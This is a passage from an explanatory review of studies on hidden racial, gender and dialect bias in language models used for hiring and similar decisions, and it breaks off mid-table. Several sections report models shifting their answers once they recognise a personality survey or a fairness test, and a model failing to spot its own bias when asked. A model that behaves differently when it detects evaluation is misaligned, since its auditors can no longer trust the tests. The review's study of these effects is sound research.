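Women received longer explanations with more reasons, and Muslims received fewer reasons than Christians. The second finding needs replication, because its 40 pairs come from only eight scenarios put to five models. Of the 25 directional comparisons the study reports, four were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

Qwen3 32B had by far the largest differences in length, averaging 74 words a pair, compared with 13 for Llama 3.3. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other. A limit on answer length may explain part of this, because preliminary reasoning counted toward the limit but Veldanda deleted it before measuring the answers. Long reasoning may therefore have left little room for the explanation.

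Instructions to ignore personal characteristics and to explain every decision with equal care did not significantly reduce the differences in length, tone or hedging. Veldanda suspects that models acquire these habits in pretraining. But if much of the difference is random variation, an instruction to be fair would not reduce it either.

### Words that predict a decision

An auditor can also compare the text a model reads with the decisions it makes, without using rationales. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) gave six open models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each job, the models chose between two equally qualified applicants, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". The order in which the applicants appeared strongly affected some models' choices. Ministral chose the woman for 1% of jobs in one order and nearly 100% in the other. Llama 3.1 chose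 her for 41% of jobs in either order, so the researchers studied it in detail.

The researchers could see Llama's stereotypes only by comparing many decisions. The words in an advertisement explained about half of the variation in how likely Llama was to choose the woman, even for advertisements held back for testing. Llama leaned towards women when the text mentioned empathy, typing or flexible hours, and towards men when it mentioned aggression, supervision or night shifts. A mention of career counselling skills raised the woman's chances by 7.6 percentage points.

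The pattern is better evidence about Llama than about Indian employers. The researchers compared it with advertisements on another Indian website where employers had asked for men or women. Llama's associations between words and women had a correlation of only about 0.1 with those employers' associations.

These results don't prove that the words themselves changed Llama's choices, since jobs with night shifts also differ in other ways. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) addressed this by writing their own advertisements. Six small open models gave women lower scores when the text used words like "competitive" and "decisive", but the job titles changed along with the wording. In the experiment on race, the titles stayed the same, and candidates who were not white scored markedly lower when the text used phrases like "seamless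 cultural fit".

Llama's stated reasons were less consistent than its choices. It normally declined to choose in 6% of cases. When Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told it to be disagreeable, it declined in 64%, often objecting that the choice would be discriminatory. When they told it to be careless, it declined in 27% and sometimes wrote that it couldn't be bothered. The task and the advertisements were the same, so the difference in the reasons came from the personality it was told to adopt.

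### Can a model state an unwritten rule?

In *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that models absorb people's unstated preferences along with their stated ones, and can put the unstated ones into words if someone pushes them past their first answers. They think researchers should use models this way to expose those preferences to criticism. Their example is peer review, in which researchers score one another's papers and write comments.

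1. The researchers collected 26,731 papers submitted to 46 academic conferences, with their review scores and comments. GPT-4o condensed each paper into a structured summary.
2. They paired papers from the same conference whose scores differed by more than one standard deviation. This gave over 14 million pairs, from which they drew 5,000 at random.
3. They showed OpenAI's o3-mini 50 of the pairs, told it which paper had scored lower, and asked for five hypotheses about why.
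4. For every pair and every hypothesis, a model voted three times on whether the higher-scoring paper was better in that respect, rating its confidence in each vote from 0 to 10. The side with more total confidence won, so one "no" at 9 would beat two "yes" votes at 4 and 3.
5. They took 50 pairs that no hypothesis explained and asked for five new hypotheses. After four rounds they had 20, and at least one of these explained 97% of the pairs.
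6. Separately, they asked the model 250 times what makes one paper score higher than another, without showing it any papers. They call the criteria it gave here its *priors*. The *posterior* of a criterion is the share of real pairs that it explained.
7. GPT-4o then recorded which of the 20 criteria the human reviewers had mentioned in their comments.

The table shows the results for five of the criteria.

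| Criterion | Frequency among priors | Pairs explained | Reviews that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical rigour | 92% | 18% | 57% |
| Links with neighbouring fields | 6% | 77% | 1% |
| Little background knowledge needed | 2% | 59% | 7% |
| Clear place in the literature | 30% | 65% | 50% |
| Simple presentation | 14% | 50% | 45% |

Across all 20 criteria, how often reviewers mentioned a criterion correlated at 0.49 with its frequency among the priors and at −0.14 with the share of pairs it explained. Three other models gave similar results, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.65 for the priors and −0.16 to −0.22 for the share of pairs explained. Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers write about rigour but also reward a good story, though they seldom admit it. The researchers also cite earlier work which found that social science reviewers pay more attention to how a study frames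 its question than to its methods.

If this is right, a model's first answer about why someone was rejected would be as conventional as an employer's, but its later answers might be less conventional. That would be a serious objection to the view that models can only repeat acceptable reasons.

### Weaknesses in the argument

The correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 20 criteria. By the standard formula, the true value behind the −0.14 could be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.32. That correlation also depends heavily on one criterion, links to neighbouring fields, and would be about −0.02 without it. It therefore gives little reason to think that reviewers avoid mentioning what they reward. About half of the reviews mention a paper's place in the literature or its presentation, so some of the supposedly unwritten criteria are not hidden.

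A larger problem is that the model evaluates its own hypotheses. Three students checked GPT-4o's labels for the review comments, but apparently no human readers checked whether the higher-scoring papers were better linked to other fields. When the two papers switched places, the model gave the same verdict only 77% of the time.

The shares of pairs explained are also hard to interpret. Tossing a coin would pick the higher-scoring paper in half of the pairs, and only 8 of the 20 criteria did better than that. The 18% for rigour may only mean that the model could not identify the more rigorous paper, whereas a mention of another field is easy to spot. Bao and colleagues report that the model was less confident about rigour. They also found that 89% of its verdicts stayed the same when it had the full papers, but a model might be unable to judge rigour from a full paper too.

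The 97% coverage is less impressive than it sounds. If the model's 20 verdicts on each pair were random but positive at the observed rate, at least one would be positive in more than 99.9% of pairs.

Bao and colleagues also infer hidden criteria from what the stated ones leave unexplained. Reviewers' praise and criticism on the 20 criteria accounted for only 6% of the variation in their scores. Unstated preferences could explain some of the remaining 94%, but so could disagreement between reviewers, qualities that are not among the 20 criteria, and the crude labels, which recorded only praise, criticism or no mention. Even a criterion that predicts scores might not influence reviewers. To test whether it does, a researcher could rewrite a paper to tell a better story without changing its findings, and see whether its scores improved.

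Finally, the procedure needs the scores to form the pairs and to tell the model which paper did worse. It is therefore closer to an outcome audit in which a model suggests what to compare, and it does not show that a model can recover a hidden criterion from reviewers' writing alone. Such an audit may well be useful, because a model can propose many criteria that an auditor would not have thought of.

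### The proposal for hiring

Bao and colleagues suggest applying the same idea to employers. A model would rank résumés and explain its ranking, first citing education, experience and skills. Under further questioning, it might mention factors such as perceived cultural fit, for example that an applicant's previous employers had a different culture from the hiring firm's. The researchers describe this proposal in a few sentences and report no experiment.

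Nobody appears to have carried it out since. Arcuschin and colleagues also had a model propose hidden criteria and tested them properly on controlled pairs, but they were looking for biases in models, not employers. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) infers how much weight a model gives to different factors by adapting an experiment that economists use on human recruiters, but it leaves a systematic comparison with real recruiters to later work.

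The proposal also lacks the kind of data that made the study of peer review possible. If a model ranks the résumés itself, its reasons can at best explain its own ranking. It might mention cultural fit because it was trained on sociologists' articles about elite firms, whether or not the employer cared about fit. To learn about the employer, a researcher would need the employer's decisions on many applications, including the rejected ones.

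The two imaginary worlds with identical rejection letters, where only world A's employers secretly rejected people because of their origin, show what the decisions would add. Suppose a model had the applications and decisions as well as the letters, and proposed that employers prefer applicants born in the country. A researcher could test this on pairs of one foreign-born applicant and one other in which exactly one was called back. With world A's callback rates of 45% for foreign-born applicants and 55% for the others, the applicant born in the country would be the successful one in this share of the pairs:

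(0.55 × 0.55) / (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45) ≈ 60%

In world B the share would be 50%. The applicants in this example are equally qualified, but with real applicants the researcher would also have to rule out other differences between the groups.

### Combining reasons with decisions

The same difficulty affects comparisons of wording. In the recommendations that Keita and colleagues studied, most of the warmer language about women came from the résumés. An auditor who didn't know how the résumés differed would have mistaken it for the model's own bias. Real applicants also describe themselves in different ways. A difference in wording between groups is therefore evidence about the model only if the auditor controls what the model reads and knows how much the model's wording varies when the input stays the same.

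Even ordinary rationales become more useful when the decisions are recorded too, because an auditor can check whether the model applied its stated rule to everyone. Suppose it rejected 60 applicants with names like Jones for having less than five years' experience. The auditor can find the applicants with names like Baker who had no more experience and count how many the model accepted. If it accepted most of them, lack of experience cannot be the whole explanation for the 60 rejections.

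## Prejudice that models show without stating it

A researcher can study a model's view of a group by asking the model about the group, or by changing a detail associated with the group and seeing whether the model's judgements change. These two methods often give different results. A model may describe Black people warmly when asked about them, yet judge someone harshly for writing in a Black dialect.

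### The same message in two dialects

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects with the *matched guise* technique, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted it for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). Their prompts never mentioned race and used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English, as well as a set of unpaired tweets. One of the paired tweets begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", translated as "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

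The researchers put each tweet into a phrase such as "a person who says this tends to be", and measured how probable the model found various adjectives as the next word. With paired tweets, they could compare the two probabilities for an adjective *x* and average over all pairs:

score(*x*) = average of log [ *P*(*x* | dialect tweet) / *P*(*x* | standard tweet) ]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A model that treated the dialects alike would score about zero.

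The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, in which Americans chose the words that best described various ethnic groups. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The older models' five strongest associations with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Overall, the models' associations agreed best with the answers from 1933 and less well with those from each later study.

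When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only favourable adjectives, such as "brilliant", but their strongest associations with the dialect were all unfavourable. Post-training probably explains much of this contrast. GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback, unlike its predecessor GPT-3. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the direct descriptions rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. The associations with the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

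The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious work. The occupations they linked least with the dialect, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly require a degree. Those they linked most with it included cook, soldier and guard. In an imaginary trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time if the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1% if it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence 27.7% of the time if the tweet was in the dialect and 22.8% if it was in standard English.

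These tasks are far from real decisions, since courts and employers do not judge people by matching a verdict or an occupation to a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues describe the models' stereotypes as more negative than any that researchers have recorded in humans, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the people in those studies described a named group, while the models judged speakers whose group was not named. A fair comparison would require people to judge the same tweets.

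The difference between the dialects is harder to dismiss because the researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and found that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results. They call the prejudice "covert" because the text never mentions race. They did not test whether a model knows about the prejudice and hides it, as a person discriminating covertly would.

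### Sorting words by race and gender

GPT-4 did very well on direct tests of prejudice. One such test asks questions that nobody could answer from the information given, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, hadn't worked hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 correctly answered that it didn't have enough information 98% of the time. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, later published in the journal *PNAS*), Bai, Wang and colleagues looked for prejudice that such tests miss.

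They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people pair words for social groups with other words. The version for models uses their choices instead of reaction times. A prompt lists words in random order and tells the model to write one of two labels after each. For school subjects and gender, the score is:

bias = (share of science subjects labelled "boy") + (share of humanities labelled "girl") − 1

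A fully stereotyped answer scores 1, an even one 0 and a fully reversed one −1. In a typical response, GPT-4 labelled five of seven science subjects "boy" and five of seven humanities "girl", which scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1. Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, the researchers found biases on 19 of 21 topics, nearly all in the stereotyped direction.

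A second task measured bias in decisions. Each model wrote short profiles of two people, then chose which of them should do what. GPT-4 tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a white candidate for an executive one, and to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben one on management. The eight models again showed bias on 19 topics, though it was weaker than in the word task. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own responses for bias, it largely failed to detect any. An auditor who relied on the model's own account would therefore have missed most of the bias that the task revealed.

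Judging people one at a time, with a yes or no answer for each, reduced GPT-4's bias but did not remove it. The model approved members of marginalised groups and others for favourable roles at similar rates (97% and 93%), but it approved 85% of members of marginalised groups for unfavourable roles, compared with 59% of others.

GPT-4's word associations also partly predicted its decisions. Each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the chance of such a decision would be 73% at a score of 1. However, the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt, so GPT-4 had already written its associations when it made the decision. Some of the correlation may reflect consistency with its earlier answer.

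The most striking scores may reflect associations with colour rather than race, because "black" and "white" can refer to either. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When asked directly, the model endorsed racist associations in 49.6% of cases before post-training and 8.1% after. In the word task, the share of responses that linked "black" with unpleasantness, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. The share was almost the same, at 93.6%, when the researchers specified in the prompt that the words were colours. When they used racially distinctive names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, it fell to 38.5%, a bias in the other direction.

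The researchers concluded that the model treated the words as colours, so its training against racism had no effect. They supported this with a test on a smaller Llama 3 model, where replacing the internal representation of "black" and "white" with one taken from a sentence about race reduced the biased share from 97.3% to 71.2%. A high score on the original test is therefore poor evidence of how a model would treat a person called DeShawn. It is better evidence that post-training can reduce a bias when the model represents the subject as race, but leave it in place or even increase it when the model does not.

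### Newer models and harder tests

Both kinds of result also appear in more recent models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) repeated the dialect test on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT model. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets but had the models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and laziness. All three models generally gave the dialect versions worse ratings. The gaps were largest for traits like articulateness and very small for determination.

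Some of these ratings are debatable, since a model could call a casually spelled tweet inarticulate without any prejudice against its author. Rating the same message as less intelligent is harder to justify. The gaps mostly grew when a model saw both versions together, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3, although the increase was less consistent in other Llama models. This fits Bai and colleagues' finding that direct comparisons bring out more bias, and matters for employers who rank applicants against each other.

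Naming the dialect often made the side-by-side ratings worse. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the earlier study by Hofmann and colleagues, where open mentions of race produced favourable answers. But Hofmann and colleagues asked for a description of African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about the quality of a tweet. A model could have learned to praise the group while still rating its dialect poorly.

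Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word task on 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. (For OpenAI, this meant comparing two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.)

| Models | Average bias without reasoning | Average bias with reasoning |
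|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias in the OpenAI and Anthropic models but hardly changed it in the other two. It also had no significant effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative connotation of "cause", a word people use more often with damage than with happiness. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in values that developers taught the models. If so, the associations might remain and affect tasks where the model does not recognise a stereotype.

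*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used a medical version of the word task and found an average bias of 0.38 across several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Chat. Bias was highest for race, averaging 0.61. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that six leading models, given descriptions of everyday situations, avoided bias when a prompt used obvious terms but still showed it when the wording was subtler.

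The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), which asks questions about people whose group the model has to infer from their characteristics. When the text did not contain the answer, all eight open models gave more stereotyped answers than when the prompt named the group. But three commercial models, including GPT-5-mini, showed almost no bias in either case. Developers may therefore be able to remove this kind of bias, at least from answers to questions. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silenced Biases* that many tests count a refusal to answer as fairness, so low bias scores still need careful interpretation.

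### Approved answers to questionnaires

Models also tend to give answers that make them look good when they can identify a questionnaire as a personality test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a 100-question survey in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. With one question at a time, GPT-4 scored 3.25 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.87 for neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. With 20 questions at a time, it scored 4.20 and 2.02. Across the five traits in the survey, the average shift was 1.20 times the standard deviation of human scores.

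Two further results suggest that the answers changed partly because the models recognised the test, though asking questions in batches might also affect answers for other reasons. After seeing five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that it was taking such a survey, its answer to a single question shifted about as much as in a batch of five.

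Rewriting every question in the negative roughly halved the shift, so a habit of agreeing with statements cannot fully explain it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) had nine models choose between equally flattering statements instead of rating each one separately. This substantially reduced socially desirable responding while largely preserving the test's ability to detect personalities that the researchers had assigned to the models.

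The same tendency is a problem for researchers who use models to simulate public opinion. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) gave three models descriptions of 5,441 imaginary Americans and asked how each would answer ten survey questions. The models chose socially approved answers more often than real respondents did. Asking them to be sincere or to think analytically did not reliably help. Neutral wording in the third person, such as "How would this respondent assess" a policy, brought two of the three models closer to the real answers. But most of the improvements depended on the particular questions, so they might not carry over to others.

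Even if a model's answers matched the survey perfectly, they would miss some prejudice, because people also give socially acceptable answers to surveys. If an auditor asks a model about older applicants, the answer comes from a model trained on the words of people who conceal their views, and it may also change with the setting.

### Finding race inside a model

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's answers by examining its internal activity. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) looks for race in the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. It uses a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict a racial group from such a list. If *h* is the list, and *W* and *b* are what the probe learns, then:

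*P*(group | *h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

The softmax function turns the probe's scores for the groups into probabilities that add up to 1. A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains information about race, but not that the model uses it. A recruiter may likewise know an applicant's age without letting it affect the decision. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the model's output changes.

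In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, make yes-or-no decisions on imaginary university and job applicants whose names suggested their race. Gemma admitted 62% of white university applicants and 50% of Black ones. Telling it not to discriminate made its bias worse.

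The researchers looked for a *race subspace*, a part of the model's internal activity that carries what the model has inferred about race. Suppose one application is from Greg Baker and another, with different qualifications, is from Jamal Jones. Let *h*(Baker) and *h*(Jones) be the model's internal lists at the last word of each prompt. The researchers replaced one part of Baker's list with the same part of Jones's:

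*h*′ = (*h*(Baker) outside the subspace) + (*h*(Jones) inside the subspace)

If the subspace encodes only race, the model should now decide as if Baker's application had Jones's name on it but kept Baker's qualifications. The researchers used a computer to search for the subspace that best produced this result across many pairs, then tested it on new pairs. In Gemma, the swap produced the expected decision 85% of the time for admissions and 84% for hiring. Guessing would be right about half the time. The best figure for Llama was 72%.

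This is good evidence that the information influenced Gemma's decisions. The subspace may not represent race alone, though, because the search swapped names, which also suggest gender and other things. The subspace was also large, taking up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma's internal lists of numbers.

The researchers next replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average for all races. They measured bias on a scale from 0, where race never changes a decision, to 50, where the model always accepts two of the four racial groups and always rejects the other two. Averaging reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in admissions (from 13.5 to 5.8) and by 38% in hiring (from 8.6 to 5.3). The correction overshot somewhat in admissions, where Gemma now accepted 63% of Black applicants and 58% of white applicants.

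The method did not transfer well. A subspace from the admissions task also reduced bias in hiring, but it failed when the researchers merely presented the applicants' details as a bulleted list. Gemma then rejected nearly everyone, which lowers the bias score without making the model fairer. The subspaces from Llama were even less useful in new settings. Karvonen and Marks had more success using a single race direction in larger models, but an auditor can't assume that a measurement from one prompt will hold for another.

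Gemma's racial bias also reversed when the prompt stated the applicant's race. With names as the only clue, it favoured white applicants over Black ones by 12 percentage points. When the prompt stated race instead, it accepted 19% of white applicants and 57% of Black ones. A tester who used only explicit labels would have found only the bias in favour of Black applicants.

### An association is not a decision

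These associations may not harm anybody. Knowing stereotypes is part of understanding what people write, and a model that labels "engineering" with "boy" in a word game might still assess engineers fairly. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model with no associations, because it might be unable to recognise stereotypes. They also note that researchers dispute how well such associations predict behaviour, in people as well as in models.

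Hiring experiments support doubts that a model's word associations predict its decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.52 on Apsel and Jones's stereotypes without reasoning. But when Karvonen and Marks had the same model answer yes or no about job applicants, it favoured Black candidates over white ones. A prediction based on its word associations would probably have got the direction wrong.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* examines an association that seems to have no effect. It tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black one. The margin of error for the difference in approval rates is about 0.6 percentage points, so any real gap must be small.

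Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two versions grew through most of the layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The researchers took this difference from a middle layer, multiplied it by 40 and added it to applications with white names that the model had approved. The model then rejected nearly all of them. The reverse change, which moved rejected applications with Black names towards the white average, had little effect.

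This shows that the internal difference can affect decisions when it is amplified 40 times, but changing a name adds it only once. Adding differences between names of the same race had much less effect, which suggests that race mattered, but those differences were also smaller, so the intervention was weaker. The experiment used only 32 approved applicants. In another model, Qwen2.5, the effect ran mainly in the opposite racial direction. For this mortgage task, the sceptic is right that the model had a racial association and decided fairly.

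The sceptic's reply is weaker as a general rule. Gemma 2B did use what it inferred from names, and Karvonen and Marks found gaps that appeared only when they added realistic details about an employer. Equal decisions can also hide differences in the internal signals of expertise that *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* measured. Auditors test names more often than any other detail, and a model that treats Baker and Jones alike might still mark down an applicant whose cover letter contains features of African American English. Hofmann and colleagues did not test realistic job applications, so their results are a reason to run that paired test but cannot replace it.

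### Prejudice without a motive

A model can learn an association that no writer gave as a reason for a decision. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* (2022) describes studies of large collections of ordinary text, which found that African American names appear near negative words more often than European American names do. They also found that words for women appear near words about family more often than words for men do.

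Text can contain statistical traces of prejudice even when it leaves out the motives people conceal. A model could learn from news reports, jokes and stories to associate names like Jamal Jones with trouble, even if no employer ever admitted to rejecting anyone because of their name.

The evidence about where the prejudice came from is weaker. Hofmann and colleagues trace the bias against African American English to web text, and their most drastic example is openly contemptuous writing that parodies the dialect. They argue that developers filter out and train against the racism they recognise, but do not give models examples that teach equal treatment of the two dialects. On this account, the prejudice was visible in the training text, but developers overlooked it.

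These studies show that models can hold associations they do not state, and that these associations sometimes affect decisions. None of the studies changed the pretraining text to see which prejudices a model would then learn, so they do not show where these associations came from. A model's negative associations with a dialect could come entirely from people who mocked it in public, even if no employer's hidden bias had left any trace in the text.

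## Whether models reproduce employers' hidden bias

If models picked up employers' preferences from text, a researcher could study hidden discrimination cheaply by sending applications to a model instead of to employers. For this to work, models would at least have to favour the same groups as employers, but in most recent tests they don't.

### Fourteen models, one set of applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) modelled their test in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* on Kline and colleagues' experiment with large American companies. They created four pairs of applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, each judged 24,024 of these pairs. Thirteen of the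 models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender.

Each model played a hiring manager and answered only "yes" or "no", so the experiment measures the models' decisions but provides no written reasons to compare with them.

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It chose only the white name in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, would not be significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for testing 14 models.

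The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the other twelve models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap. The table shows OpenAI's models in order of release.

| Model | Released | Racial gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
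| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | Not significant | 0.68 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |

The figures for GPT-oss-120b should be read with some caution, because the model advanced 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same advertisements and instructions. Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

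GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is almost identical to the 2.1-point gap among the companies that Kline and colleagues tested, but the relative effects differ because the companies contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for 91%. A Black name reduced an applicant's chance of a positive response by about 8% at the companies and about 2% with the model. It raised the chance of rejection by about 3% at the companies and about 27% with the model.

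The claim that models changed direction also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023 in the experiment. Gao and colleagues suggest that a common cause shifted both the race and gender gaps, since models with a larger gap on one tended to have a larger gap on the other. In their published figures, the correlation is about 0.3 across the thirteen models with both results. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is about −0.1, so there is no sign of a common cause among the later models.

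### Other tests of GPT-3.5

The results of other experiments on GPT-3.5 differ from those of Gao and colleagues, and from one another. If the model had simply absorbed employers' preferences, those experiments should also have found that it favoured white men.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 people's applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, changing names and pronouns to suggest each combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight models, including GPT-3.5, read the résumé and an interview transcript, summarised the applicant's qualifications and gave a rating from 1 to 5. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants.

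The researchers then varied the task for GPT-3.5. They reworded the request, left out the summary, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The pattern persisted each time, so having the model write about an applicant before rating them apparently made little difference in this task.

*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) tested how GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. The model scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men and white women 0.22 points higher, but it scored Black men 0.30 points lower.

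These differences are tiny, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer hired everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get a job. Compared with similar white men, white women's chance of being hired would be 1.4 percentage points higher and Black women's 1.7 points higher, while Black men's would be 1.4 points lower. An auditor who compared all Black applicants with all white ones would find a difference of only 0.07 in score, because the results for men and women largely cancel out.

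*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two more résumé experiments, both on the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias. The other found neither, but found discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

The experiments used different jobs, application materials and answer formats, and perhaps different versions of the model. Any of these might explain why the results differ. Gao and colleagues measured GPT-3.5-turbo well under one set of instructions, but their result is weak evidence that models of that period shared employers' preferences.

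### Where the older pattern still appears

Some studies find that models penalise minority applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) list several in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, including a 2024 audit of ChatGPT by Louis Lippens. They point out that other researchers also had models judge applicants one at a time but found the opposite, so the format alone cannot explain the difference.

Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes a November 2026 *PNAS* study in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the applicant's gender from the remaining text 81% of the time. When models then screened the résumés, the average gap between men and women was close to zero. But women did worse in some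 occupations that men dominate and better in some that women dominate.

SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) describes the bias as building up from résumé writing to résumé screening. ABC Color's *La IA refleja estereotipos de género al hacer currículos* (2026) adds that the models' salary recommendations were biased. This pattern resembles the mixed gender preferences of the companies Kline and colleagues studied more closely than a uniform preference for women does.

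Vohra and Ravikiran's own experiment found no clear racial bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, accepted or ranked people in hiring, lending and medical triage, based on applications that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

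The models often recognised the simplest tests. When four candidates had identical applications under different names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a request, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. So the researchers also disguised the comparison by mixing stronger and weaker applications. The models called this version a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no racial difference in the rankings.

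These results cover a narrow situation, with only twelve basic applications for each type of decision. The instructions were minimal and left out the details about an employer that brought out gaps in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also found little or no average bias between name groups when models compared applicants with a clear job description. But when the models portrayed occupations, they strongly associated particular jobs with gender.

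### Post-training as the explanation

Several researchers suspect that developers reversed the bias by accident. The later version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that efforts during post-training to correct bias may have led models to favour women and minorities. Gao and colleagues propose that early models reproduced a preference for white names from their pretraining text, that later post-training pushed models too far the other way, and that better methods then brought them close to neutral.

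OpenAI's models fit this sequence, but Gao and colleagues tested only finished models. GPT-3.5 had already been through post-training with human feedback, so its preference for white names does not directly measure what it learned in pretraining. Developers also change many other things between generations, including the pretraining data.

Comparing the same model before and after post-training gives better evidence. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) did this with ten pairs of models. Across 177 occupations, the models chose between two candidates with different qualifications, and each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status.

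The table shows how these details changed the odds that a model would choose a candidate, calculated from the reported changes. The last column shows how the same details changed the rate of positive replies from human employers, according to a review of 169 field experiments in several countries.

| Groups compared | Before post-training | After post-training | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
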